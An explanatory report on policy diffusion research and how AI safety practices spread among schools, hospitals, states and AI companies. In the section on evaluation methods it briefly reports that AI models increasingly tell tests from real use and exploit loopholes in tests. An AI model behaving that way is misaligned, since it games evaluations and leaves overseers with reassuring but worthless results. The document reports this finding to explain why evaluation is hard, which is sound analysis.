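# How safety practices spread or stall among organizations that deploy AI

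## What spreads, and between which organizations

Organizations that use AI systems need rules for using them safely, ways to test them and a way to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere. Most borrow at least some of these from one another, from the companies that build the systems or from governments. Political scientists have studied this kind of borrowing, which they call policy diffusion, for more than half a century, mostly among the American states.

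AI guidance for schools is an early example of practices spreading between state agencies. Oregon's education department published the first state guidance in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Washington followed in January 2024, the fifth state to do so according to GeekWire's *Washington issues tech roadmap for educators*. *Human-Centered AI Guidance for K–12 Public Schools* (2024), from Washington's Office of Superintendent of Public Instruction (OSPI), centers on a short formula: begin with human inquiry, use the AI tool, end with human empowerment. Officials in North Carolina and Ohio built on the formula. Wisconsin's officials labeled some of their material "borrowed from" Washington, and the Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for AI Policy Development* (2024) takes its definitions of AI, with credit, from Washington's first version.

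*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts 61 citations from one state to another in the guidance of 35 states and Puerto Rico. In 53 of them, the citing state only pointed to the other state's work. In the remaining eight, it took something specific, such as a passage or a model. Publishing early did not guarantee influence. Only four states cite California's guidance, which came out a month after Oregon's.

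### Norms, methods and lessons

A safety practice is a norm, evaluation method, procedure or lesson meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Some kinds spread much more easily than others.

A norm is easy to copy because it is a text. Wyoming could adopt Washington's definitions with almost no effort, and a company can do much the same with a rival's published policy. The large AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Anyone can read these documents and write a similar one, even without the staff to carry it out.

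Evaluating what an AI system does or could do takes skill as well as instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A school district that copied a testing procedure word for word could therefore get a reassuring but worthless score, with nobody on staff able to recognize the problem.

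Lessons from incidents spread only if somebody admits failure. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a hospital's note-writing tool invents a drug allergy and a nurse catches the error in time. Every other hospital with the same tool would benefit from knowing, but the hospital that reports the error faces awkward questions from patients, lawyers and perhaps the vendor. Most of the burden of spreading an evaluation method falls on the organization that adopts it, which has to provide training and staff, whereas the burden of sharing an incident lesson falls on the organization that already has it. Many incident lessons are therefore probably never shared.

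### Who borrows from whom

A developer builds AI models. A deployer puts an AI system to use, whether it built the system or bought it. The large AI companies are both. There are few of them, they watch each other closely, and they can change a model as well as test it. Bengio and colleagues note that most of these companies' risk management is still voluntary.

Most organizations that deploy AI don't develop it. A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot sees the product and the vendor's account of it, and has to consider its competitors. Hospitals and schools usually worry less about competitors and more about the authorities that oversee them. Public agencies buy under procurement rules and often have to publish their policies, so they are easier to study than private firms and are probably overrepresented in the research.

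Organizations that may not use AI systems themselves also influence which practices deployers adopt. Legislatures and regulators can require a practice. For example, a 2025 Ohio law requires every school district to adopt an AI policy, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* (2026). Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develop methods that others may use. Nonprofits write material for anyone to use. State officials cited one such group, the school initiative TeachAI, in 28 of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues read. They cited no single state in as many.

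All these organizations adopt a practice when they formally take it up, for example by publishing a policy, and implement it when they carry it out in daily work. An Ohio school board adopts an AI policy when it votes, and implementation begins when a teacher checks a new tool against that policy before using it in class. The gap between adoption and implementation can be large. Memon and colleagues cite 2026 surveys by the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup in which 59% of educators reported using AI for school work and teaching, while 18% reported any formal guidance from school administrators. By summer 2026, 35 states had published guidance. Adoption with little or no implementation is shallow compliance, which organization scholars call decoupling.

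### Four causes of spread

Diffusion means that one organization's adoption of a practice makes another's more or less likely. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, stresses that the term refers to this influence and not to the mere fact that something has spread. Organizations can also adopt the same practice without getting it from each other. For example, thirty-five states may have written AI guidance because ChatGPT reached all their classrooms at once.

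Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities and distinguished four kinds of influence. They write of cities "learning" or "competing" but acknowledge that this is shorthand for decisions made by mayors, council members and officials. In companies and hospitals, too, individual people make the decisions.

Learning means adopting a practice because of evidence about its results elsewhere. A child who has watched someone get burned on a hot burner, for example, keeps her own hand away. For Gilardi, results include how hard a policy was to carry out and how much political support it kept. Karch (2024) notes in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* that lawmakers may copy a policy because they think it will help them win reelection. An official can thus learn, in this sense, that a rule is popular without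 knowing whether it prevents harm.

Emulation means adopting a practice to resemble a prominent peer, whatever its results. Shipan and Volden, who call it imitation, give the example of a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. This child is paying attention to the brother, unlike the child at the burner, who is paying attention to the act and its result.

Competition means adopting or avoiding a practice because of what rivals would gain or lose. For example, a shop might open on Sundays because the one across the street does, or a city council might put off a smoking ban for fear that diners will drive to the next town.

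Coercion means that a more powerful body requires or blocks adoption. American states raised their drinking ages under threat of losing federal highway money. Some state legislatures blocked adoption by barring cities from passing stricter smoking rules, a strategy the tobacco industry favored.

Real decisions mix learning, competition and imitation. When a city bans smoking in restaurants, a neighboring city's council can watch how the ban works and where the diners go. If the first city is larger and richer, the council may simply want to look like it.

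### From whether policies spread to why

The research began when Jack Walker, a young professor at the University of Michigan, was supervising interns in the state capital and noticed that lawmakers kept asking agency officials whether other states had precedents for a program (Baumgartner, 2006). He followed up with a study of 88 programs, *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (Walker, 1969). Walker defined an innovation as any program new to the state adopting it, however old it was elsewhere. This definition suits AI well, since a practice that is routine at an AI company can be new to a school district.

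For each program, Walker scored each state by dividing the years between its adoption and the last state's by the years between the first state's and the last's. If the first state acted in 1900 and the last in 1950, a state that acted in 1910 scored 0.8. Walker averaged a state's scores over all programs to measure how innovative it was. A flaw in the score, which Boehmke and Skinner (2012) explain in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, is that a state that had never adopted a program got zero, the same as the last state to adopt it.

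Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, doubted that innovativeness was a single trait at all. South Dakota came last in Gray's overall ranking and was still among the first ten states to pass one of the laws. Gray was more interested in the shape of the process. Sociologists had found that new ideas, from hybrid corn among Iowa farmers to new drugs among doctors, tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, with few adopters at first, then many in quick succession, then a slow tail of latecomers. One explanation is contact between those who have adopted and those who have not, and Gray wrote it as an equation:

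$$A_t = A_{t-1} + b\,A_{t-1}(L - A_{t-1})$$

Here $A_t$ is the share of states that have adopted by year $t$, $L$ is the largest share that will ever adopt, and $b$ measures how strongly contact produces new adoptions. Growth is slow when there are few adopters to copy, and again when few states are left that will ever adopt. For fair-housing laws, Gray estimated $b$ at 0.32 and $L$ at 0.39. When a tenth of the states have adopted, the equation predicts a gain of about 0.9 percentage points in the next year. The gain peaks at 1.2 points when about a fifth have adopted, and falls below half a point at 35%.

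The equation fitted all twelve laws that Gray tested, in education, welfare and civil rights, and explained at least 93% of the variation in each. But a straight-line model did almost as well, and the contact term made a statistically significant difference for only six of the laws, none of them on civil rights. Contact could not explain how some laws spread. Eighteen states passed aid for mothers with dependent children in 1913, the second year that any state had it, and these were states where the Progressive Party was strong. Nine states had merit systems for welfare staff before the Social Security Act, 32 more adopted them after it, and the last seven did so once the federal board required it. Gray also conceded that an S-shaped curve does not by itself show that adopters influenced anyone, because many small independent causes can produce the same curve.

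So far, state guidance on AI in schools has roughly followed a pattern of fast early growth and slower growth since. *How states are guiding schools to think about AI* (Axios, 2023) counted two states with guidance in November 2023. Education Week (2024) reported 23 in September 2024, and *More than half the states have issued AI guidance for schools* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reported at least 28 in July 2025. The count was 35 by August 2026, which means 21 more states had guidance after the first ten months and another 12 after the next 23. These counts come from different organizations, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The pattern fits states responding separately to ChatGPT about as well as it fits states copying one another.

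Gray's data also left out most of what happened after a law passed. Gray's model treated adoption as permanent, although Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia had revoked compulsory school attendance. Gray also noted that a legislature can adopt a program and never fund it. This is a serious gap for safety practices, because dropping a bad practice may be the most useful thing one organization can learn from another.

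Over the following decades the field grew to hundreds of articles, according to *The Diffusion of Policy Diffusion Research in Political Science* (Graham, Shipan and Volden, 2012). *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) combined a state's own politics and its neighbors' choices in one model, whereas earlier researchers had studied them separately. Gilardi wrote in 2016 that showing that a policy spreads was no longer much of a contribution, and that the hard part was distinguishing the causes.

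The reason a practice spreads affects how useful it is to those who adopt it. Shipan and Volden argue that learning from effective policies leads to good outcomes, while plain copying can leave a government with a policy that does not suit it. They could not directly observe how well each city's smoking rules had worked, so they treated wide adoption elsewhere as an opportunity to learn. They justified this by citing health research showing that smoking restrictions work and by noting that the restrictions were rarely repealed. Washington's formula had no comparable record when other states began to borrow it. About eighteen states published guidance in the eight months after Washington's, less than one school year, and it is hard to see what results they could have learned from.

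A practice can become standard among AI companies, hospitals or city agencies while nobody knows whether it prevents harm. Most of the direct evidence on AI dates from 2025 and 2026 and shows which organizations adopted which practices. The tested explanations of why practices spread come from studies of lotteries, welfare laws and smoking bans.

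## How researchers detect diffusion and separate its causes

Hundreds of American cities restricted smoking at different times and under different state laws, so researchers can try to tell the four causes apart. Gray's curve used only the total number of adopters in each year. Event-history analysis uses a separate record for every government in every year, so it can help explain why one city acted in 1985 and its neighbor did not. Berry and Berry brought the method into diffusion research with their lottery study. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) counts hundreds of studies that have used it since.

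### One record per organization per year

Suppose one hospital starts auditing the notes its AI tool writes, and ten other hospitals with the same tool do not. Researchers call those ten "at risk" of adopting an audit. If two of them start audits in the first year, researchers record a 1 for each and drop them from later years. The other eight get a 0 and are at risk again the next year. Hospitals that never start an audit get a 0 every year until the study ends. Without data on these hospitals, a researcher might notice that most adopters were large but not know whether most of the other hospitals were large too.

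The researcher then estimates what raised or lowered the chance of a 1, usually with a logistic regression. For Shipan and Volden's cities, the equation is:

$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}}=\alpha_t+\beta_1L_{it}+\beta_2C_{it}+\beta_3E_{it}+\beta_4S_{it}+\beta_5P_{it}+\gamma X_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the probability that city $i$ passes a certain kind of smoking law in year $t$, if it has not passed one before. The fraction $p_{it}/(1-p_{it})$ is the odds, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. The yearly constant $\alpha_t$ accounts for whatever made these laws more or less common everywhere that year, such as a national health report. $L$, $C$ and $E$ measure learning, competition and emulation, while $S$ and $P$ measure two forms of coercion. $X$ stands for the city's other circumstances, such as population, income and education, and $\gamma$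 for their weights. Each $\beta$ is the estimated weight of one cause, and a rise of $d$ in the matching variable multiplies the odds by $\exp(\beta d)$.

### A variable for each cause

Shipan and Volden followed three kinds of city law from 1975 to 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. Each city had a separate record for each kind, so a city that passed a restaurant law could still be recorded as passing the others. Roughly 1.5% of the approximately 34,000 records contained an adoption.

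To measure learning, they used the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the law when the year began. To measure competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population. They chose ten miles because studies of restaurant customers suggest that few people will drive farther for a meal. If a town sits beside a city five times its size and neither has the law, the town scores 5.0 and the city 0.2, because the town has more diners to lose for its size.

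To measure emulation, the researchers recorded whether the nearest bigger city in the same state had already acted. For Oakland, that city is San Francisco. To measure coercion, they recorded whether the state had its own law on the subject and whether state law barred cities from passing theirs (preemption).

Shipan and Volden tested each cause separately, alongside the control variables, and then put all of them into one model. The learning coefficient in the separate test was 3.98, so ten more percentage points of covered population multiply the odds by exp(0.1 × 3.98), or 1.49. For a city with the average chance of 1.5% a year, that raises the chance to about 2.2%. The preemption coefficient was −2.80, so preemption multiplies the odds by exp(−2.80), or 0.06, which lowers the same city's chance to less than one in a thousand.

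| Cause | Change in circumstances | Change in odds, tested separately | Change in odds, one joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 more percentage points of the state's population covered | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more uncovered neighbors | −33% | −26% |
| Emulation | Nearest bigger city has the law | about three times as likely | +58% |
| Coercion | State has its own law | −26% | −29% |
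| Coercion | State bars local laws | −94% | −94% |

In the joint model, the learning coefficient falls to 3.20 and the emulation coefficient falls by more than half, because the two variables overlap. When San Francisco passes a law, Oakland's emulation variable switches from 0 to 1, and its learning variable, the share of California's population covered, also rises. Much of what looked like copying a bigger neighbor in the separate test could equally be a response to the law's spread across the state. The coercion coefficient barely changes, because coercion comes from the state government and overlaps little with what other cities do.

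Shipan and Volden found that competition held cities back from passing a law when they could lose diners to neighbors without one but, oddly, found no sign that cities held back to attract diners from neighbors that already had a law.

The coercion result also needs careful interpretation, because the data include only coercion that discourages cities from passing their own laws. The study has no variable for a state that orders its cities to act. A city council may also skip a local law simply because the state's law already covers its restaurants, which is closer to redundancy than coercion.

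### Which effects last, and in which cities

Shipan and Volden expected emulation to fade quickly, because a city that wants to look like its bigger neighbor has no reason to wait for results. To check, they replaced each variable with its value two years earlier. The emulation coefficient fell by nearly half, from 0.456 to 0.243, while the learning and competition coefficients fell by less than a quarter. A bigger neighbor's older law therefore had less influence on cities that still lacked one. The model contains no information about whether cities repealed the laws they had copied, because a city left the data once it adopted.

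It is not certain that emulation fades. The two estimates of it have standard errors of 0.155 and 0.175, so the drop of 0.21 is not much larger than the uncertainty in either. Selection alone could also make emulation look short-lived. The cities keenest to follow a bigger neighbor would have passed a law at once and left the data, so the cities still without one two years later were those in less of a hurry.

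City size made a clearer difference. Each additional percentage point of covered population raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. A bigger neighbor's law raised the odds by 59% in the smaller city and 34% in the larger, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Fear of losing business to an equal-sized neighbor stopped having an effect at about 147,000. Shipan and Volden attribute these differences to large cities' more professional governments, which can study what others have done. State coercion worked about equally well on cities of all sizes.

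By analogy with smoking laws, a large hospital system might study how an AI audit worked elsewhere, while a small clinic might copy the hospital system's policy. This is only a guess.

### When similarity looks like influence

The learning variable measures only the opportunity to learn, so a useless law that spread for other reasons would produce the same positive coefficient. Shipan and Volden warn that the variable would be harder to interpret for a policy without clear evidence of success. Most AI safety practices lack such evidence.

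A shared cause can also look like influence. Shipan and Volden mention North Carolina, where the legislature barred localities from passing new smoking rules, effective three months later. Localities passed 89 rules in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before. Someone who knew only the dates would think localities were copying one another, when they were all trying to meet the same deadline.

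The yearly constants in the equation account for shocks that hit the whole country at once, but not for a shock confined to one state, such as a health group's campaign in its city halls. Shipan and Volden controlled for the strength of health and tobacco lobbyists in each state, but they had data only from 1994 to cover 25 years. A temporary campaign would raise adoption across the state, and the equation would attribute some of that increase to learning.

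Homophily, the tendency of similar organizations to connect, is a harder problem. Two teaching hospitals might have safety chiefs who meet every year and AI audits that look much alike. One chief may have persuaded the other, or both hospitals may have research staff and money, which would explain both the audits and the meetings.

Measuring contacts early helps a little in separating the causes of diffusion. According to *Exposure Hazard and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social Networks*, researchers often try to measure who is in contact with whom before or during a diffusion study. Contacts measured afterward may include people who met because they had both adopted the practice. But even contacts measured in advance reflect similarity, and researchers can control only for the traits they measured.

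The results also depend on when the data end. Mallinson and Jansa repeatedly ran the same model on each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, adding a year of adoptions each time. The estimated effect of neighboring states' adoptions changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted the policy. The effect was statistically significant at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies, and in some cases it gained and lost significance as years were added. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the effect was not significant at 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance by 40 and regained it by 48.

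Pioneers and latecomers act for different reasons, and a study done early in a policy's spread describes mostly pioneers. Mallinson's early work on medical marijuana found that states followed others with similar ideology, but the pattern disappeared in an update with more years of data. Mallinson and Jansa note that some early studies they have reviewed for journals are based on only 8 to 12 adoptions. They consider AI policy worth studying throughout its spread, as long as researchers don't generalize from the first years.

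### Working backward from the order of adoption

Event-history analysis usually requires a researcher to decide in advance who might influence whom. Shipan and Volden chose the nearest bigger city, and many others choose neighboring states. In *Persistent Policy Pathways* (2014; final version 2015), Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke instead inferred who influenced whom from the adoption dates. They used NetInf, an algorithm that computer scientists had designed for data such as the dates on which people fell ill or news sites picked up a story.

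If Oregon adopts one policy soon after California, that may be a coincidence, but if it does so on dozens of policies, a tie from California to Oregon explains many adoptions at once. The NetInf algorithm represents the spread of each policy as a tree that grows from its first adopters, and selects the set of ties that best accounts for all the trees together. A long delay between two adoptions makes a tie between the adopters less likely.

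Desmarais and colleagues used 187 policies to infer diffusion ties between the fifty US states. They tried many settings and kept the one that best predicted later adoptions. It inferred 300 of the 2,450 possible one-way ties from the previous 35 years of adoptions, with an average delay of two years.

Only 10 to 20% of the inferred ties joined neighboring states, so the usual assumption that states copy their neighbors misses most of the network. Florida was a leading source in the inferred network, although older rankings placed it about twelfth. It was seldom the first to adopt a policy, but when it was, New York and California often never adopted it, so neither could have been the source for the states that did.

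Desmarais and colleagues checked the network against independent evidence by searching newspapers for laws "modeled after" those of a particular state. States with more such stories also had more outgoing ties. The correlation was 0.70, or 0.50 on a logarithmic scale that keeps New York and California from dominating. When they added the inferred sources to five existing event-history models, the fit improved in four, though the share of correct predictions rose by only one to three percentage points.

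Homophily can also distort inferred diffusion networks. Desmarais and colleagues simulated states that adopted policies purely because of their own traits, with no influence between them, and NetInf still inferred ties that followed those traits. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* describes a later method that infers the ties inside an event-history model, where researchers can include the states' traits. This method still cannot account for traits missing from the data.

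Network inference needs data on many practices because it identifies ties between organizations from an order of adoption that recurs across dozens of policies. With only three or four AI practices, almost any order of adoption would fit many different networks.

### Comparing the texts

Adoption dates don't show what an organization adopted, but its documents can help. In text-reuse analysis, software breaks documents into short runs of words and looks for runs that appear in more than one document. A long shared passage is strong evidence of copying, though both documents may have copied a third.

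A looser measure is cosine similarity, which compares whole documents. In its simplest form, each document becomes a list of word counts, $a$ or $b$, and the score is:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the number of times word $k$ occurs in each document. If one policy uses "disclose" three times and "approval" twice, and another uses them six and four times, the score is 1 because the proportions match. Two policies with no words in common score 0.

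*Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare business schools' AI policies with those of their universities. A high score could mean that the university imposed its wording, that the same office drafted both texts, or that the school borrowed the university's policy to save time.

Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence of diffusion, because any two documents about AI in classrooms will mention students, teachers and academic integrity. Memon and colleagues describe an earlier study that attributed the common vocabulary of state school guidance to diffusion. They counted citations, which are better evidence because the writers of the guidance named their own sources.

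*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, found that text was often repeated within a state but rarely copied between states. The copying between states mostly involved definitions, the same kind of text that Wyoming's education department took from Washington. States may still influence one another, since a legislature can take an idea from another state and write it in its own words.

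Text can also give clues about the reasons for adoption. Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018), in *Policy Diffusion*, used the networks that Desmarais and colleagues had inferred to study 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking restrictions, from 49 states between 1996 and 2013, which they sorted by topic with a statistical model. They reasoned that if states were learning, laws elsewhere in a state's network should affect how much its newspapers discussed concrete consequences, such as the effect on bars and casinos. If states were emulating, arguments of principle about freedom and health should fade as the laws came to seem normal. The results matched the prediction for learning but not the one for emulation. Newspaper coverage is only indirect evidence of legislators' motives, however, since a legislator may have read about casino revenue and still voted for the law to keep up with California.

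### What a study of AI deployers would need

Nobody appears to have published an event-history study of safety practices among organizations that deploy AI. The closest work, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), modeled when states passed their first AI law, using data from 2017 to 2022. Adoption by neighboring or ideologically similar states made no significant difference. States were less likely to pass one when unemployment was high.

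That is weak evidence against diffusion, because legislatures had enacted only 27 of the 181 AI bills in the data, so at most 27 states had adopted anything, and probably fewer. Mallinson and Jansa's results suggest that estimates made this early may well change.

A comparable study of hospitals, schools or companies would need:

- a full list of deployers, including those without the practice
- the date on which each began using AI
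- the dates on which each adopted the practice and, if it did, dropped it
- a record of who was in contact with whom before adoption
- what was known at the time about results at earlier adopters
- each deployer's size, budget, vendors and legal duties

The date when an organization becomes "at risk" of needing a safety rule is hard to determine, because employees often use AI before their employer has decided anything about it. In the survey behind *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), individual use exceeded organizational adoption in all four regions studied. Among education workers in the European Union, 86% used AI, but only 22% said that their organization had adopted it. A school's starting date could be when a teacher first used a chatbot or when the school bought a license, and the two might be years apart.

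The date from which researchers measure how quickly firms adopt safety rules can bias the results. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of organizations' use of ChatGPT, suggests that larger firms tend to take up generative AI earlier. If a researcher measured every firm from the day of ChatGPT's release, large firms would seem quicker to adopt safety rules, when some of them had been using AI for longer.

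Universities come closest to having the data needed to study diffusion. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (2025) records when universities published generative AI guidelines and counts those that had none. All 31 American universities in the sample had issued guidelines, as had 27 of 37 in Japan and 6 of 42 in China. These 64 adopters are more than most early diffusion studies had, but the 31 American ones have no non-adopters in their own country to compare with. A researcher would still need data on contacts between the universities and on what the guidelines achieved. Most other collections of university policies describe what the policies contain, according to the review in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026). One of them covers 343 universities in five countries.

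Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues assembled adoption data on 728 American state policies in *SPID*, and Mallinson and Jansa know of nothing comparable for local governments or countries. Even lists from respected organizations need checking. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* describes a review of about 1,500 bills in the National Conference of State Legislatures' AI database, nearly 400 of which had nothing to do with AI. Parinandi and colleagues had also used this database as their starting point.

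AI agents could now do much of the data collection. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, built an agent that gathers and codes data on the US Congress, and used it to reconstruct an existing index of legislative gridlock. A similar agent could search thousands of hospital and school websites for AI policies and their dates. It would find only what organizations publish, so it would miss most internal rules and nearly all private conversations between safety officers about what worked.

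## Learning from other organizations' results

People learn from another organization's results only if they are unsure what those results will be. A hospital administrator who is certain that a safety check works, or that it doesn't, has no use for another hospital's results. One who is unsure starts with a rough guess, revises it after seeing those results, and then decides whether to use the check.

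### Revising a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns those steps into arithmetic:

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(\text{not }W\mid E)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid\text{not }W)}$$

$W$ means that the practice works, and $E$ is the evidence from earlier adopters. $P(W)$ is the prior, the belief in $W$ before seeing $E$. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the practice worked than if it didn't.

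Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to draft patient notes, and 10% of the notes enter the record with errors (all the numbers are invented). A checklist for nurses would either cut that to 5% or change nothing. The safety chief gives the checklist a 30% chance of working, or odds of 0.43. Another hospital that uses the same tool with the checklist checks 200 of its notes and finds errors in 10. That result is about 28 times as likely if the checklist works as if it doesn't, so the odds rise to 12 and the chief's estimate rises to 92%.

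Suppose the checklist costs $100,000 a year in nurses' time and saves $200,000 if it works. Then it is worth adopting when the chance that it works is above 50%. The other hospital's results have changed the decision. A more skeptical chief who started at 1% would end at 22% and still not adopt it. A chief who started at zero would stay at zero however many notes the other hospital checked.

Hardly anyone in a hospital or state government does this calculation, but it is a useful standard because it shows that evidence should change people's minds only if the evidence would have looked different had the practice failed.

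### Evidence from children's health insurance and welfare

Researchers can't see officials' beliefs, so they look at whether governments move toward policies that have worked elsewhere. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) did this using the changes that American states made to the Children's Health Insurance Program between 1998 and 2001. Volden calls what the states did "emulating", but copying a program because it succeeded is learning.

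The method pairs every state with every other state, once as the possible borrower and once as the possible source, so fifty states make 2,450 pairs a year. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* that a pair scores 1 when the borrower adopts something the source already had the year before. Volden tracked details such as income limits, benefits, waiting periods and copayments. If Ohio introduced a copayment that Indiana already had, the pair with Ohio as borrower and Indiana as source would score 1. So would Ohio's pair with every other state that had copayments, so a single score shows very little. Researchers therefore look at whether, over thousands of pairs, states move toward successful programs more often than toward failing ones.

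States responded to evidence that a policy had succeeded in other states. That evidence mattered more for changes that made the program cheaper than for changes that made it more expensive, and more for decisions by legislatures than by administrative agencies. States also made their policies more like those of states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not simply those of their neighbors.

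There are two reasons for caution. First, if every state tightens its program for its own reasons, each one that does so moves closer to the states that tightened earlier, and the method counts this as copying. *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence* (Boehmke, 2009) proposed a corrected version, which led to different conclusions when applied to state policies on pain management. The second reason comes from *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008), which compared a model in which governments learn from one another's experiments with one in which they learn only from their own. The two models produced such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

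In *Failures*, Volden (2016) studied whether states drop policies that have failed elsewhere, using the welfare-to-work policies of the fifty states from 1997 to 2002. Success meant getting welfare recipients into jobs, shrinking the welfare rolls or reducing poverty. When two states had the same policy and it failed in one, the other was much more likely to abandon it.

A policy that does badly in one state may also be doing badly in another, so some of these states could have been reacting to their own results. According to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, states more than 70 points apart on an ideology scale were far less likely to learn from each other. Conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies had failed in liberal states. This suggests that officials choose whom to learn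 from, although similar states may also share the conditions that made the policy fail.

Expertise also mattered. States with professional legislatures, where members earn almost $100,000 a year, were more likely to abandon a failing policy early than states whose legislators earn less than $10,000. This may be the most encouraging of the studies for safety practices, since it suggests that organizations can learn to drop bad practices, at least where someone is responsible for paying attention to the results.

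### Learning that took fifteen years

In the early 1980s, rich countries began paying hospitals a fixed sum, set in advance, for each type of patient, instead of reimbursing them afterward for things like beds and days of care. The fixed sum rewards hospitals for treating people efficiently. Researchers at Yale had developed the best-known version, which Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, adopted in 1983.

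Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009), in *Learning From Others*, tracked the reform in 19 countries from 1980 to 2005, using 369 yearly records. For each country and year, they estimated what a careful official would have concluded from other countries' experience. They compared how long those other countries had used the new system with the trend in their public health spending over the previous five years. They weighted the estimate by its statistical reliability, so that a pattern based on one or two unusual cases counted for little.

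In a model that assumed a constant effect, other countries' results made no difference. When the researchers let the effect change over time, it was absent in 1985 and strong by 2000. In 2000, a country was about 20 times as likely to introduce or revise the system when the evidence pointed to a marked fall in spending as when it pointed to a marked rise. Those are two extremes, and ordinary differences in the evidence would have mattered less.

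Gilardi and colleagues had expected the opposite, because sociologists argue that early adopters care about results while later ones adopt a practice because it has become respectable. They offer a fairly Bayesian explanation for their result. Officials need time to hear about a reform, and the first few cases are not very reliable, so it makes sense to wait. They also warn that the reform was technical and caused little party conflict, and that they would expect politics to matter more for something like pensions.

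### Who listens to whom

*How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy* points out that any political influence is hard to study from adoption records, because governments run by the same party also tend to have similar problems. Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides what each official sees.

Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, included two experiments in national surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read about another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Those ideologically inclined to oppose the policy were less willing to learn more, but stressing that it had succeeded or that officials of their own party had adopted it could overcome this reluctance. Supporters of such policies were less interested when the example came from the other party. The experiments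 measured officials' interest in learning about a policy, which may not lead them to vote for it.

Nationality seems to be less of a barrier to learning from others than political party. *Studying policy diffusion at the individual level* (Butler, De Vries and Solaz, 2019) found that local officials in Europe did not favor examples from their own country over foreign ones.

Gilardi and colleagues describe a cruder kind of bias, which Lee and Strang found in their research on cuts to the public sector. Governments responded to evidence that the cuts had helped other economies and ignored evidence that they had hurt them, though under Bayes' rule both should count. Officials also differ in which results they respond to. Gilardi (2010) studied cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries and found that right-wing governments responded more to the cuts' effect on other governments' election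 results, while left-wing governments responded more to their effect on unemployment.

Across many policies, results may not be the main influence on what spreads. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 state policies from seven decades. Proximity best predicted which states would adopt a policy next between 1950 and 2000, and political alignment has done so since. A policy doesn't become more effective because a neighboring state has it, but the data don't include how well the policies worked, so some of this spread could still be learning from nearby or friendly states.

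### Three conditions for learning

Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that good policies spread, and bad ones fall away, only when states learn from one another. They define a good policy, roughly, as one that brings more benefits than costs or achieves what it set out to do. Learning requires experiments others can observe, time to learn from them, and policymakers with the incentives and expertise to do so.

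Their main example is from spring 2020, when California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order against COVID-19. By April 2, 38 states had followed the first adopters. The whole process took little more than two weeks. States had a plausible theory that the orders would work but almost no results to learn from. Mask mandates spread more slowly. Only a few states had one in April, and over the following months researchers could compare places with and without them. One study estimated that mandates in 15 states had prevented 230,000 to 450,000 cases. By August most states had a mandate, including some that had earlier argued against one. Learning was probably not the only reason, since infections were rising again and prominent Republicans had begun to recommend masks.

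According to New Books Network's summary of Shipan and Volden's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, states fall back on competition, imitation and coercion when the conditions for learning are missing, and learning is harder when a policy is complex or fits badly with existing practice. The book's evidence comes from American states, so applying these findings to organizations that deploy AI is an inference.

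When a country changed how it paid hospitals, anyone could look up its health spending before and after. AI deployers tend to publish policies rather than results, and a published policy doesn't show whether anyone follows it or whether it works. The results they do publish are likely to be the favorable ones, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

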